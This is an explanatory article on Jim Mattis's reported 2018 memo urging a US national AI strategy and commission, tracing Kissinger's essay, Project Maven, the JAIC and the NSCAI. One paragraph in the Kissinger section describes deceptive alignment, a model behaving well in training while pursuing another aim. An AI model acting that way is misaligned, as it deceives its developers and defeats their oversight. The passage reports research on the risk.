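# Jim Mattis's reported 2018 memo to President Trump on a national AI strategy

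## What the memo reportedly said and how it is known

In May 2018 Jim Mattis, then the United States secretary of defense, reportedly sent President Donald Trump a memo about artificial intelligence (AI). According to press accounts, he asked Trump for a national AI strategy, a government-wide plan that sets goals for the technology and assigns people and money to reach them. He also asked for a presidential commission, a temporary advisory body that usually includes members from outside government. The New York Times reported the memo on August 26, 2018. The text does not appear to be public, so outsiders know its content only through the press.

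### Mattis, China and the Pentagon's interest in AI

Mattis was secretary of defense from January 20, 2017 to January 1, 2019. He had served in the Marine Corps from 1969 to 2013 and retired as a general after running US Central Command, which directs American military operations in the Middle East and Central Asia. A defense secretary oversees a very large budget and can set up offices inside the Pentagon, but has no authority over universities, schools or civilian research agencies, so a national plan had to come from the president or Congress.

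Mattis's influence on Trump by the summer of 2018 is in doubt. Two days after the Times story, Watson and Weisgerber (2018) cited Lara Seligman of Foreign Policy in the Defense One newsletter *The D Brief*. Seligman wrote that Mattis had been one of the most influential voices around the president but had lately "been losing more arguments than he's winning", with the Space Force, Iran and North Korea as examples. Mattis resigned that December. In his resignation letter, which Fortune (2018) reported, he wrote that Trump deserved a defense secretary "whose views are better aligned" with Trump's.

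Mattis had spoken about AI in public well before the memo. On a West Coast tour that included Amazon and Google, he told WIRED that his department needed to do more with the technology, according to an extract on the security site OODA Loop. In February 2018, flying home from a week in Europe, he told reporters that AI had made him doubt his theories of warfare. *Artificial intelligence poses questions for nature of war* (2018), an Agence France-Presse dispatch in the Jamaica Observer, reports that Mattis had long distinguished the nature of war, which he considered fixed because it is human, from its character, which changes.

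WIRED had asked Mattis about China. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. The plan relied partly on "military-civil fusion", which the technology news site VentureBeat described as work with companies such as Baidu and Tencent. Eric Schmidt then chaired both Google's parent company and the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. At a Washington event in November 2017, he predicted that China would catch up by 2020, pull ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. C4ISRNET, a military technology outlet, reported the remarks in January 2018, though it misdated the Chinese plan to 2016. It added that Schmidt wanted a "Sputnik moment", a national push that would join government and private industry. Six months after Schmidt's remarks, Mattis reportedly asked for something very similar.

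The White House had shown less urgency. Its National Security Strategy of December 2017 named AI as critical to growth and security, but C4ISRNET found it unclear how the administration meant to advance the technology. On the day of a White House summit on AI in May 2018, O'Brien (2018) wrote in *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI* that Trump had not said much about the subject, "if anything". At the Pentagon, a senior official named Griffin said that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was "not yet in it". The Next Web (2018) quoted Griffin as adding that America's adversaries understood the uses of machine learning very well and that it was time the United States did too.

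### Project Maven and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

Project Maven was the Pentagon's first large attempt to use AI in war. A 2017 Department of Defense memorandum set up its team, put a project office under the department's intelligence chief, and required monthly progress reports. Maven's software tagged types of objects in video from drones and other platforms so that analysts could narrow down what to look at. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, the algorithms did not choose targets or order strikes, and the project cost about $70 million in 2017, out of a defense budget of about $600 billion.

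Google supplied some of the AI software for Maven, and many of its employees objected. A former employee told the Center for Public Integrity that when colleagues heard "drones", they thought of automatic target recognition and then quickly of targeted killing. In the spring of 2018, thousands signed a petition calling on the company to stop. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and less than a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Another contractor, the image-recognition startup Clarifai, stayed. Its chief executive, Matt Zeiler, told VentureBeat's readers that the company had chosen to work on Maven in the interest of national security.

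Maven was small, but the Pentagon took the loss of Google hard. Fighter jets come from defense contractors, whereas the best AI work was going on in companies that had no need of military customers. On June 28 an internal Pentagon memo, which the Center for Public Integrity obtained, went to about 50 officials with a warning that the department had "stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative" and had to win over the experts it needed. (This is a separate document from the one Mattis reportedly sent Trump.)

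A day earlier, Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan had ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to coordinate the military's AI projects. According to National Law Review's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update*, the JAIC would report to the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, speed up the delivery of AI tools and spread their use across the department. Jack Shanahan, the general who had run Maven, was due to lead it. Its first big project was to apply AI to search and rescue after natural disasters, which the Center for Public Integrity called a politically shrewd choice.

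The Pentagon could set up the JAIC on its own authority, but Mattis reportedly asked Trump for action that the Pentagon could not take alone.

### The reported content

VentureBeat, the government technology site MeriTalk, and *James Mattis Asks White House to Develop National AI Strategy* (Edwards, 2018) each summarised the Times story. Together, their accounts make three points.

- **The United States was falling behind.** Mattis wrote, in VentureBeat's summary, that the country was not keeping pace with China. Edwards has "China and other countries". Neither account gives the measure he had in mind, which could have been spending, research, trained people or fielded weapons, and these would not all have given the same answer in 2018.
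- **The president should create a national strategy.** VentureBeat likened the request to China's plan. Whether Mattis drew that comparison himself or the writer supplied it, one cannot tell. No account mentions a budget, a deadline or an agency that would take charge.
- **The president should appoint a commission.** Its task would be "inspiring a whole of country effort", in MeriTalk's version of the quotation. Mattis wanted the country to lead in more than "matters of defense". He wanted it to lead as well in the "transformation of the human condition", a phrase that he took from an essay by former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger.

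The third point is unusual for a defense secretary. A request for more military AI funding or for help with reluctant companies would have been less surprising. VentureBeat's newsletter read "whole country effort" as a hint at more partnerships with private firms. That is a reasonable guess given the recent Google dispute, but none of the quoted words refer to companies.

### When it happened

None of the three accounts gives the day Mattis sent the memo. MeriTalk places it in May, shortly after May 10, the day the administration announced the Select Committee on AI, a group of federal officials (Vanian, 2018, *White House to Create Artificial Intelligence Task Force*). VentureBeat reported that he sent it "weeks after" that announcement. If both are right, Mattis sent it in the last week or so of May.

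When Mattis wrote the memo, Google's employees had already signed their petition, but the company had not yet announced its withdrawal, so he cannot have been responding to the withdrawal. The JAIC did not exist yet either. By the time the public heard of the memo, Trump had signed the annual defense authorization act, through which Congress created its own AI commission. He signed it on August 13, according to a list of Pentagon news on the site of the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit.

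| Date in 2018 | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| May 10 | The White House announces the Select Committee on AI at a summit with technology companies | Vanian |
| Later in May | Mattis reportedly sends Trump the memo | MeriTalk, VentureBeat |
| June | Google announces that it will leave Project Maven | Center for Public Integrity |
| June 27 | Patrick Shanahan orders the creation of the JAIC | National Law Review |
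| August 13 | Trump signs the defense authorization act | 315th Airlift Wing |
| August 26 | The New York Times reports the memo | Edwards |

### One newspaper, several echoes

Edwards, MeriTalk and VentureBeat all credit the Times, and none claims to have seen the memo or spoken to anyone who had. Their agreement adds little support to the Times story, since all three would have repeated any mistake in it.

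The Times seems to have had fairly good evidence. Edwards describes the memo as "obtained by the publication", so its reporters were working from a document rather than someone's memory of it. That makes the quoted words more trustworthy than an unnamed official's paraphrase. Edwards's description leaves open who gave the memo to the newspaper and why, how long it was, and whether Trump ever read it.

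The copies differ in small ways. MeriTalk calls the document a "letter", while Edwards and VentureBeat call it a "memo". VentureBeat quotes Mattis as asking for "a whole country effort", and MeriTalk has "whole of country". Both present the words as a quotation, so at least one of them miscopied. "Whole of country" is probably right because it follows the stock Washington phrase "whole of government", though an editor might have changed the wording to match that phrase. The meaning is the same either way. MeriTalk makes a slightly more serious slip in its opening sentence, where it applies "whole of country" to the national strategy. In the quotation later in the article, the phrase describes the effort that the commission would inspire.

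Very little of Mattis's own wording is available. The longest quotation, in MeriTalk, is 29 words from a single sentence, and five of those words are Kissinger's. The claim about China and the request for a strategy are known only from secondhand paraphrase.

### Confirmation, release and later records

Neither Mattis, the Pentagon nor the White House appears to have confirmed, disputed or released the memo, though a brief remark to a reporter could have gone unnoticed. Reporters had an obvious early chance to ask about it on August 28, two days after the story, when Mattis and General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took questions at the Pentagon in what Watson and Weisgerber called a "very rare" press briefing. In the transcript that the Department of Defense (2018) published, reporters ask about Yemen, Syria, Afghanistan, North Korea, Turkey, lead paint in Army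 housing and the cost of a Space Force, but nobody asks about the memo. Mattis brings up AI once, in his prepared remarks, where he lists the JAIC among the department's recent changes and calls AI a "potentially game-changing capability".

That silence is weak evidence, because Mattis had no reason to volunteer a private message to the president and reporters had more urgent subjects to ask about, such as wars. The lack of any known denial slightly supports the Times story, since the administration readily contradicted the newspaper, but it is far from confirmation.

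Later records have so far added nothing about the memo. The most likely place to find more would be the papers that the Pentagon gave to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that requested government records on AI. EPIC (2020) published a first batch in March 2020. It includes budget paperwork from December 2018 for a transfer of $10.0 million to the commission that Congress had created under section 1051 of the defense act. This paperwork has no bearing on what Mattis had written to Trump seven months earlier. No later book appears to reproduce the memo or describe it from first-hand knowledge.

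In an undated opinion piece for the military news site SOFREP, McWillie complained that the memo was "still unreleased" and that the public knew little more than that it existed. He took this as a sign that officials had exaggerated ideas of AI's harms and benefits, and that every level of government had too little expert understanding of it. He argued that people who could improve matters were being left out of the conversation. He also wanted somebody to address specific questions, such as who is to blame when a machine-learning system fails to flag a terrorist.

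McWillie somewhat overstates the case, because the Times had reported the gist of the memo as well as its existence. His inference about expertise is also weak, since cabinet secretaries routinely advise presidents in confidence, and a confidential memo may be well or badly informed. But he is right on the main point, that outsiders know what Mattis asked for but almost nothing about his reasons. They cannot check his evidence that the country was behind, see whether he had considered objections, or learn what he thought a commission could do that existing offices could not.

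### A false trail

A search for Mattis, Trump and an AI strategy may turn up an invented quotation that seems to fill part of this gap. In it, Mattis tells the Senate Armed Services Committee that the president has directed him to study American strategy for a world of artificial intelligence. The quotation comes from Axios' *AI wrote this story* (February 16, 2019), for which a reporter fed two genuine sentences about Pentagon policy into a new text-writing program from OpenAI and printed the output. Axios warned at the top that everything after the italicised introduction, including the quotations, was untrue, but the warning is easily lost when someone copies a passage from the page. The invented text is also close to real events, including an executive order on AI that Trump had signed that same week. Even without the warning, the date shows that the testimony is false, because the item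 has Mattis testifying as defense secretary "on Thursday" and by February 2019 he had been out of office for more than a month.

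## Kissinger's essay and the phrase the memo borrowed

The phrase "transformation of the human condition" is the only part of the memo that readers can trace to a public text. It appears word for word near the end of Kissinger's *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay in the June 2018 issue of The Atlantic. Monthly magazines usually come out some weeks before their cover date, so Mattis could have read the essay in May.

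### From the printing press to AI

Kissinger, who had served Presidents Nixon and Ford, became interested in AI at a conference on transatlantic issues in about 2015. He nearly skipped the session on it, but stayed because the speaker described a program that would soon challenge the champions of Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. The program had improved by playing against itself. Kissinger, who admitted that he lacked technical competence, went on to organise informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities.

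Kissinger starts with the printing press, which let people store and spread knowledge. Over time, evidence and individual reasoning displaced religious doctrine as the main way of understanding the world. He credits this Age of Reason, or Enlightenment, with shaping the modern political order. He thinks the internet has already weakened the habits of mind behind the Enlightenment, because people look up facts without their history or context, search engines tailor results to each user, and political leaders have little time to reflect.

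Kissinger thinks AI goes further, because people may come to depend on conclusions they did not reach and cannot follow. The Enlightenment began with philosophical ideas that a new technology then spread, whereas AI has come first and is still "in search of a guiding philosophy". He thinks nobody is well placed to supply one, because philosophers know too little about how AI works, scientists want to push its limits, and companies see enormous profits in it.

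The dates weaken Kissinger's comparison. Gutenberg printed his Bible in 1455, some two centuries before the Enlightenment began, so printing was also a powerful technology that arrived long before the philosophy Kissinger associates with it. AI may therefore be less of a reversal than he believed. That is only mildly reassuring, because Europe fought long religious wars in the intervening years.

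### Three concerns

Kissinger worries first that AI will produce results nobody intended, because it lacks the context that people take for granted when they give instructions. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was meant to make friendly conversation in the style of a 19-year-old girl but produced racist and sexist remarks. He doubts that better instructions would have solved the problem, because people disagree about what is offensive. He mentions that some technologists thought the experiment was badly designed, but he does not really answer them. If they were right, Tay's failure is evidence of carelessness in one product, but not much evidence about AI in general.

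He also expects AI to change how people think and what they value, even when it does what they want. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the world's best Go players with moves that no human had conceived. Kissinger writes that people had played Go partly to learn strategies they could use elsewhere in life, whereas the program's only purpose was to win. He asks whether its moves were beyond the human brain or whether people could learn them.

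His remaining concern is that AI may reach the right answer without being able to explain it. He imagines a driverless car that has to choose between killing a grandparent and killing a child. Asked to justify its choice, the car could truthfully say only that it followed mathematical principles, or that it had been trained to act and not to explain. Kissinger treats this as a threat to civilisation as well as an engineering problem. Every age has had some way of explaining the world, such as religion in the Middle Ages and reason in the Enlightenment, but a society that lived by unexplained machine conclusions would have none.

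### Means and ends

Kissinger writes that automation finds the means to goals people have set, while AI deals with ends and "establishes its own objectives". He emphasizes AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that started with only the rules of chess and surpassed human masters within hours.

AlphaZero's designers, however, set its goal. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program played against itself and received a score *z* for each finished game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. During the game, its neural network predicted that score as *v*. Training reduced the squared error (*z* − *v*)² and pushed the network towards the moves that its look-ahead search had favoured. AlphaZero learned which positions and moves lead to a win, but those are means in Kissinger's sense.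 He almost concedes this later in the essay, when he writes that AI is likely to win "any game assigned to it".

Even AlphaZero's methods were less alien than Kissinger suggests. Silver and colleagues found that it had independently discovered each of the twelve most popular human chess openings and played them frequently in training.

A little over a year later, Kissinger took the opposite position in *The Metamorphosis* (The Atlantic, August 2019), written with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Daniel Huttenlocher, dean of the computing college at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals". They cited the 2018 essay approvingly, without mentioning that they were correcting it.

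A better version of the original worry is that an AI system could in principle end up with goals that nobody chose, though AlphaZero is a poor example of this. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. A model might therefore behave well in training while pursuing some other aim, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Barez and colleagues do not think that the standard safety methods, which work on a model's outward behaviour, are robust against it.

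### What Go players learned

Professional Go players have learned a good deal from Go programs. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a strong Go program to grade 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. To check whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves, the researchers looked separately at the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from the program's own choice and found that those had improved too.

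Something similar seems possible in chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, and four top grandmasters got better at solving positions that illustrated them. The sample is very small, but it is enough to show that people can learn at least some of AlphaZero's concepts.

Kissinger's fear about values has more support. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the standard corner openings in professional Go. For years, the four most common patterns made up about 8–13% of those played. After a strong Go program became publicly available in 2017, the top four's share rose to as much as 37%. The new patterns were better, but players had put the program's estimate of their winning chances ahead of their own preferences. The best players changed the most. Choi and colleagues think this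 is because the programs do not explain their suggestions, so only an expert can work out why a move is good.

AlphaGo is probably not solely responsible for either the improvement or the narrowing in human play. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another. Professionals have sustained more interdependent positions since 2016, but the increase began after 2008, when much weaker programs were in use. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) dates the peak in opening variety to the early 1980s and describes AI's disruption as modest and short-lived compared with four centuries of games. This finding concerns variety rather than quality, so it does not contradict the improvement that Shin and colleagues found, but it makes it harder to hold machines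 solely responsible for the narrowing.

### How far people can explain AI reasoning

The concern about unexplained conclusions has held up best, although the driverless car's imagined reply is out of date. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that newer models can justify their actions in English. But a fluent justification may not match the computation that produced the decision.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace that computation inside the network. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found evidence that the model first identified the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. This does explain a very short piece of reasoning, but the same method struggles with long prompts and long chains of inference.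 *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that most of the detailed analyses cover small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, and are still far from explaining planning or deception in the largest systems. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may grow.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher kept returning to this theme. In *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI* (The Wall Street Journal, 2021), they predicted that AI would challenge "the primacy of human reason". The National Interest cited their book, *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future*, as a sign of Kissinger's curiosity at the age of 100. In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (The Wall Street Journal, 2023), they again compared AI with the printing press. They wrote that printing had spread human thought, while the new technology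 distils it and opens a gap between what people know and what they understand.

### Yuk Hui's reply

In *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?*, the philosopher Yuk Hui (2019) rejects the premise in Kissinger's title. He argues that the Enlightenment continues as technology, which carries one kind of rationality across the world. On this view, a learning machine is a product of the Enlightenment, not its replacement. Hui also objects that Kissinger treats the Enlightenment as purely intellectual. European powers used navigation and military technology to colonise other peoples, and placed the West at the centre of a single history that everyone else had to join.

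Kissinger and Hui are partly addressing different questions. Kissinger worried that people would stop reasoning for themselves, which could happen even if machines were the height of rationality. But Hui also asks which philosophy Kissinger wants, and Kissinger's essay doesn't make this clear. Hui's alternative is "technodiversity", in which societies develop technologies that reflect their different ideas of nature and humanity. He compares it to changing direction instead of going faster. He is much clearer about what he rejects than about what an AI built on this idea would look like. He also accepts that China or Russia would lose its competitive edge by slowing down.

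Hui also wonders why an essay on human reason ends by urging the United States to make AI research a national priority. This slightly misstates the ending. Kissinger wanted the country to study AI's implications, above all in relation to "humanistic traditions". But he first noted that other countries had made AI a major national project, so the essay contained an element of rivalry before Mattis used it.

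### Two readings of the phrase

Kissinger complained that governments were more likely to investigate AI's uses in "security and intelligence" than to explore the "transformation of the human condition" that AI had begun to produce. He did not define that transformation, but the rest of the essay suggests what he meant. He expected extraordinary benefits in medicine and clean energy, and he feared that AI would diminish human competence and turn human experience into data.

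In the sentence MeriTalk quotes, Mattis asks for an effort that would make the United States "a leader" in it. He kept Kissinger's contrast between defense and everything else, but asked for leadership rather than the exploration Kissinger wanted from governments.

This can be read as a defense secretary accepting Kissinger's criticism. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Mattis often described a "more lethal" military as his chief aim and saw AI as one way to achieve it, so he was conceding something when he told the president that defense was only part of the matter. The concession fits with his remark to reporters that February that AI had made him doubt his theories of warfare. He also had no need to draw on Kissinger if he only wanted money for weapons. On this reading, leading might mean guiding the change well, or thinking about it before other governments did.

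A less charitable reader will think the memo turned Kissinger's philosophical warning about what AI would do to human beings into a race, since Mattis reportedly asked how the United States could lead. It is odd to want to lead a transformation before deciding whether it is a good one. VentureBeat's summary also pairs his request with the complaint that the country was not keeping pace with China. Kissinger later moved somewhat in this direction. In the 2019 Atlantic article, he and his co-authors called the AI revolution unstoppable and warned that attempts to halt it would "cede the future" to others.

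The published words slightly favor the second reading, though I am interpreting a single sentence. It gives leadership as the aim for both defense and the human condition, and the quoted words include nothing about study, limits or philosophy. Mattis may well have believed that AI's effects reached far beyond defense and that the United States should therefore come first. He was also trying to persuade Trump, who was probably more open to an appeal to American leadership than to a worry about the Enlightenment. A line elsewhere in the memo about what the commission should study could easily make the other reading more likely.

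## The proposal for a presidential commission

Mattis probably took the idea of a commission from Kissinger's essay as well. In its second-to-last sentence, Kissinger urges the government to consider "a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to help develop a national vision". The blog Boing Boing (2018) quoted that passage on May 18, about a week before Mattis seems to have sent the memo. A coincidence is unlikely because Mattis also used Kissinger's phrase about the human condition in the sentence describing the commission's task.

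Mattis and Kissinger may have wanted different things from the commission. Kissinger had run a similar exercise in the 1950s, the Special Studies Project, which the politician Nelson Rockefeller created. He recalls in *A Letter From Dr. Henry A. Kissinger* that it gathered "leading thinkers" to write papers on the Cold War and explain to Americans what their government found hard to tell them. Mattis reportedly wanted a commission to inspire a "whole of country effort", which is closer to mobilisation than to reflection. No press account names the people he would have put on it.

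### Powers and limits

A president can create a commission by executive order, without a vote in Congress, and choose its members and its subject. Such a body can hold hearings and publish a report, but the Congressional Research Service (2016) notes that federal advisory committees may not make policy or issue regulations. Mattis's commission could therefore have urged more spending on AI or closer work with Google, but could not have ordered either.

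A presidential commission also cannot force anyone to cooperate unless Congress gives it the power to do so. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Legislation to Grant Additional Power to the President's Commission* concluded that Congress could give a presidential commission on organized crime subpoena power, but advised against letting it hold people in contempt on its own authority. Trump had run into this limit a few months before the memo. He set up a commission on election integrity in May 2017, but many states refused to hand over the voter records it wanted, and he dissolved it in January 2018 before it produced a final report.

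A commission that Congress creates is also only advisory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026), it differs from a presidential commission in that members of Congress appoint at least some of the commissioners and the report goes to Congress, usually as well as to the president. Presidential commissions typically report only to the president or an agency head. A law also fixes a congressional commission's subject and closing date, so a president who loses interest cannot simply shut it down. Critics complain that legislators use commissions to put off hard decisions and then ignore the advice.

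By contrast, a committee of officials can carry out what it agrees on because its members run agencies. But it brings in no outside opinion, and its members have little reason to criticise their own work.

### The White House summit and the Select Committee on AI

When Mattis wrote his memo, the White House already had a committee of officials, the Select Committee on AI. The White House had announced it on May 10, 2018, at a summit for more than 100 officials, academics and business leaders. O'Brien reports that Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft attended, along with banks, retailers and drugmakers, and that the White House kept the press out. The guests met in small groups to discuss research, worker training, regulation and the uses of AI in industries from farming to health care.

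Michael Kratsios, Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, made the administration's case in a speech printed in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018). Kratsios argued that the United States already led the world, with nearly twice as many AI startups as its closest competitor, more AI researchers than any other country and 13 of the top 20 universities in the field. He said the government would pay for basic research, open up its data and help workers retrain, but that often the best thing it could do was "get out of the way". He pointed out that Americans had not regulated flight before the Wright brothers took off.

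Within weeks Mattis was reportedly telling Trump that the country was not keeping pace. Mattis and Kratsios could both have been right, since a country can be ahead and still be losing its lead. Naveen Rao, who ran Intel's AI products, made a similar point at the time, telling O'Brien that the United States had "a nice lead that happened organically" but that other countries were organizing around AI. Kratsios's figures show where the country stood in 2018, not how quickly China was catching up.

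The Select Committee's job was much narrower than the one Mattis reportedly had in mind. The committee was to advise the White House on research priorities across agencies, improve planning, consider partnerships with industry and universities, and find ways for researchers to use federal data and computers. Its members were the government's most senior research officials, along with representatives of the National Security Council and the budget office. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the National Science Foundation, and the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, chaired it jointly.

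The Pentagon therefore co-chaired the committee, and it held a second seat through Michael Griffin, its undersecretary for research and engineering, who had doubted that the United States was in an AI arms race yet. Mattis almost certainly knew about the committee. He may have thought it too weak, or wanted a commission to work alongside it.

John Holdren, who had been President Obama's science adviser, thought the administration was late. He told O'Brien that the delay reflected wider doubts about its commitment to technology, and noted that his old job as director of OSTP was still vacant. Holdren was hardly neutral, but Trump had been in office for more than 15 months without nominating anyone, which left a deputy assistant to speak for the White House on AI. Dean Garfield, the head of a technology trade group, was friendlier and called the new attention "better late than never".

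The administration had changed its position on one social question, job losses from AI. A year earlier, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin had said they were so distant that they were "not even on my radar screen". Kratsios now called some displacement inevitable and said the government could not wait for the market to sort it out.

The committee first met in June and again on November 30. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018) describes the second meeting. Agencies presented their recent projects, including two Energy Department supercomputers, then the fastest in the world. Members discussed public comments on the Obama administration's 2016 national AI research plan and told lower-level groups to draft a new version and a way to track whether agencies followed it. This work was sensible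 but fell far short of Kissinger's national vision. The item closest to that vision was a National Science Foundation program on the social challenges of AI.

### Congress creates its own commission

Congress was already working on a commission before the memo. Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House Armed Services panel, introduced a bill for a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) on March 20, 2018. The next day, the Washington Examiner's *House lawmaker pitches new AI commission to brief Trump* (2018) reported that the commission would present its findings to the president. Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto introduced a Senate bill on May 9, according to LegiScan's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). The Senate bill died in committee, but Congress included the commission in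 section 1051 of the defense authorization act that Trump signed in August.

Stefanik's bill came out two months before the memo, so the memo cannot be the origin of the NSCAI. The bill also came out well before Boing Boing quoted Kissinger's essay. A December 2018 Pentagon email, which the Department of Defense (2020) released to EPIC, credits Stefanik's recommendation and does not mention Mattis. The memo could still have made the White House more receptive to the provision over the summer, but nothing in the public record suggests that it did.

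Stefanik's original bill proposed a commission with 11 members. The U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) proposed 15, and the final law kept that number. The secretary of defense chose two members, the secretary of commerce chose one, and senior members of congressional committees chose the other 12; Trump chose none. Mattis was still secretary of defense at the November deadline for appointments, so he had a say in the commission's membership.

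### A narrower mandate

Congress also narrowed what the commission would study. Under Stefanik's text, in Bill Sponsor's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), the commission would have considered the ethics of AI in "future applications" of any kind. NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a set of the commission's own papers, lists the ten subjects in the final law. They include ethics only for applications "related to national security and defense". The drafters added similar limits to the items on research, foreign competition, technological advantage and shared data.

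The Senate bill was the broadest. It covered job losses caused by AI and who should retrain the workers affected, as well as privacy, intellectual property and police use of the technology. It also reserved one of the commission's two top posts for an economist or an expert on the American economy. The bill was before Congress in the month of the memo and came fairly close to Mattis's wish to look beyond "matters of defense", but Congress later passed a narrower plan without these provisions.

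The reason may have been procedural. The House had sent Stefanik's bill to five committees, each with jurisdiction over part of it. A commission confined to defense would have fit more easily into an annual defense act.

### Members and money

Eric Schmidt became chairman, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, became vice chairman. The other commissioners included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google's cloud business. Google had just left Project Maven, so Moore's presence suggests that its break with the Pentagon was less complete than it had looked. Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google stood to gain from the higher government spending on AI that the commission went on to recommend, which is a reason to treat the commission with some caution.

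None of the members was a philosopher or historian. Jason Matheny's background was closest to Kissinger's concerns. He had worked on existential risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he ran the intelligence agencies' research arm. Horvitz had set up a hundred-year study of AI's effects on people and society. Most of the rest were technologists, executives or former officials.

The Pentagon was slow to find the commission's $10 million. In November 2018 a budget official suggested in an email that the money might wait until a review the following spring. A colleague replied that it could not, because the commissioners were already in place and their first report was due in about 90 days. In January a government shutdown closed the Treasury and delayed the transfer again. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) concluded that the money and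 time were probably not enough.

### What the NSCAI recommended

The commission started work in March 2019 and published an interim report that November. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (March 2020) proposed doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research to $2 billion for 2021 and testing a national pool of computing power and data for researchers. It also recommended that the head of the JAIC report directly to the secretary of defense. On ethics, it recommended training, better documentation of AI systems and a group of experts to brief the government. Congress put most of the early recommendations into its next defense act.

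The final report came out in March 2021. Its main finding was that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete with China in the AI era, which is close to what Mattis had reportedly told Trump almost three years earlier. The commission wanted non-defense research spending to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also called for a university to train digital experts for government service, green cards for everyone who earns an AI doctorate at an accredited American university, and reports on how new government AI systems would affect civil rights and liberties. By December 2024, Congress and the executive branch had carried out roughly a fifth of the commission's recommendations.

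In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work opened the report by warning that Americans had "not yet grappled" with how deeply AI would affect their economy, security and welfare. They also quoted Kissinger's remark about statecraft that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least.

### How far the NSCAI answered the memo

| | Commission in the memo | Select Committee on AI | NSCAI |
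|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The president | The White House, by office held | Congressional committee leaders (12), secretary of defense (2), secretary of commerce (1) |
| Who sits on it | Unknown; Kissinger had proposed "eminent thinkers" | Senior federal research officials | 15 people, mostly from technology companies, research and former government posts |
| Task | To inspire a "whole of country effort" | To coordinate federal AI research | To review AI for national security and defense |
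| Who receives its advice | Unknown; normally the president | The White House | The president and Congress |

Trump does not appear to have appointed a commission on AI in his first term, so the NSCAI is the closest thing to what Mattis reportedly requested. It brought in outsiders, advised the president and argued for a national effort well beyond the Pentagon. For someone mainly worried about China, it was probably a better result than a presidential commission, because it had its own budget and outlasted Mattis's tenure and Trump's first term.

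The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was less suited to inspiring the country. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued after the commission refused to release information about its meetings and records. In June 2020, when the commission had been at work for more than a year, a federal court ruled that it had to open its meetings to the public.

The NSCAI was also poorly suited to address the "transformation of the human condition". Its final report covered civil liberties, education and immigration, but the NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* described the mission from Congress as maintaining the American advantage in AI. Section 1051 supports Kissinger's complaint that governments look first at security.

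Schmidt, the NSCAI's own chairman, called for a new American commission in a 2021 Wall Street Journal article with Kissinger and Huttenlocher. This is the best evidence that the wider job remained undone. In their description, quoted by MIT News, the government would administer the commission, but "many thinkers in many domains" would staff it.

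## The call for a national strategy and the American AI Initiative

Mattis also asked for a national strategy. On February 11, 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative. It is hard to tell whether he was responding to Mattis, because the White House does not seem to have answered the memo publicly.

### The White House position in 2018

None of the press summaries by Edwards, MeriTalk and VentureBeat quotes a White House reply to the memo or mentions that anyone asked for one. The Times may have printed a comment that all three left out. MeriTalk discusses the memo alongside a White House statement on AI, but that statement dates from May 10, before Mattis wrote the memo, so it was not a reply.

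That White House statement lists what the administration had already done. Federal spending on unclassified AI research had grown by more than 40% since 2015, although some of that growth came under President Obama. Trump's 2019 budget request was the first to name AI as a research priority. The Transportation Department had issued non-binding guidance for driverless cars, and the Food and Drug Administration had approved a device that uses AI to detect a diabetic eye disease. The administration had committed $200 million in grants to science and computing education, and private companies had added $300 million.

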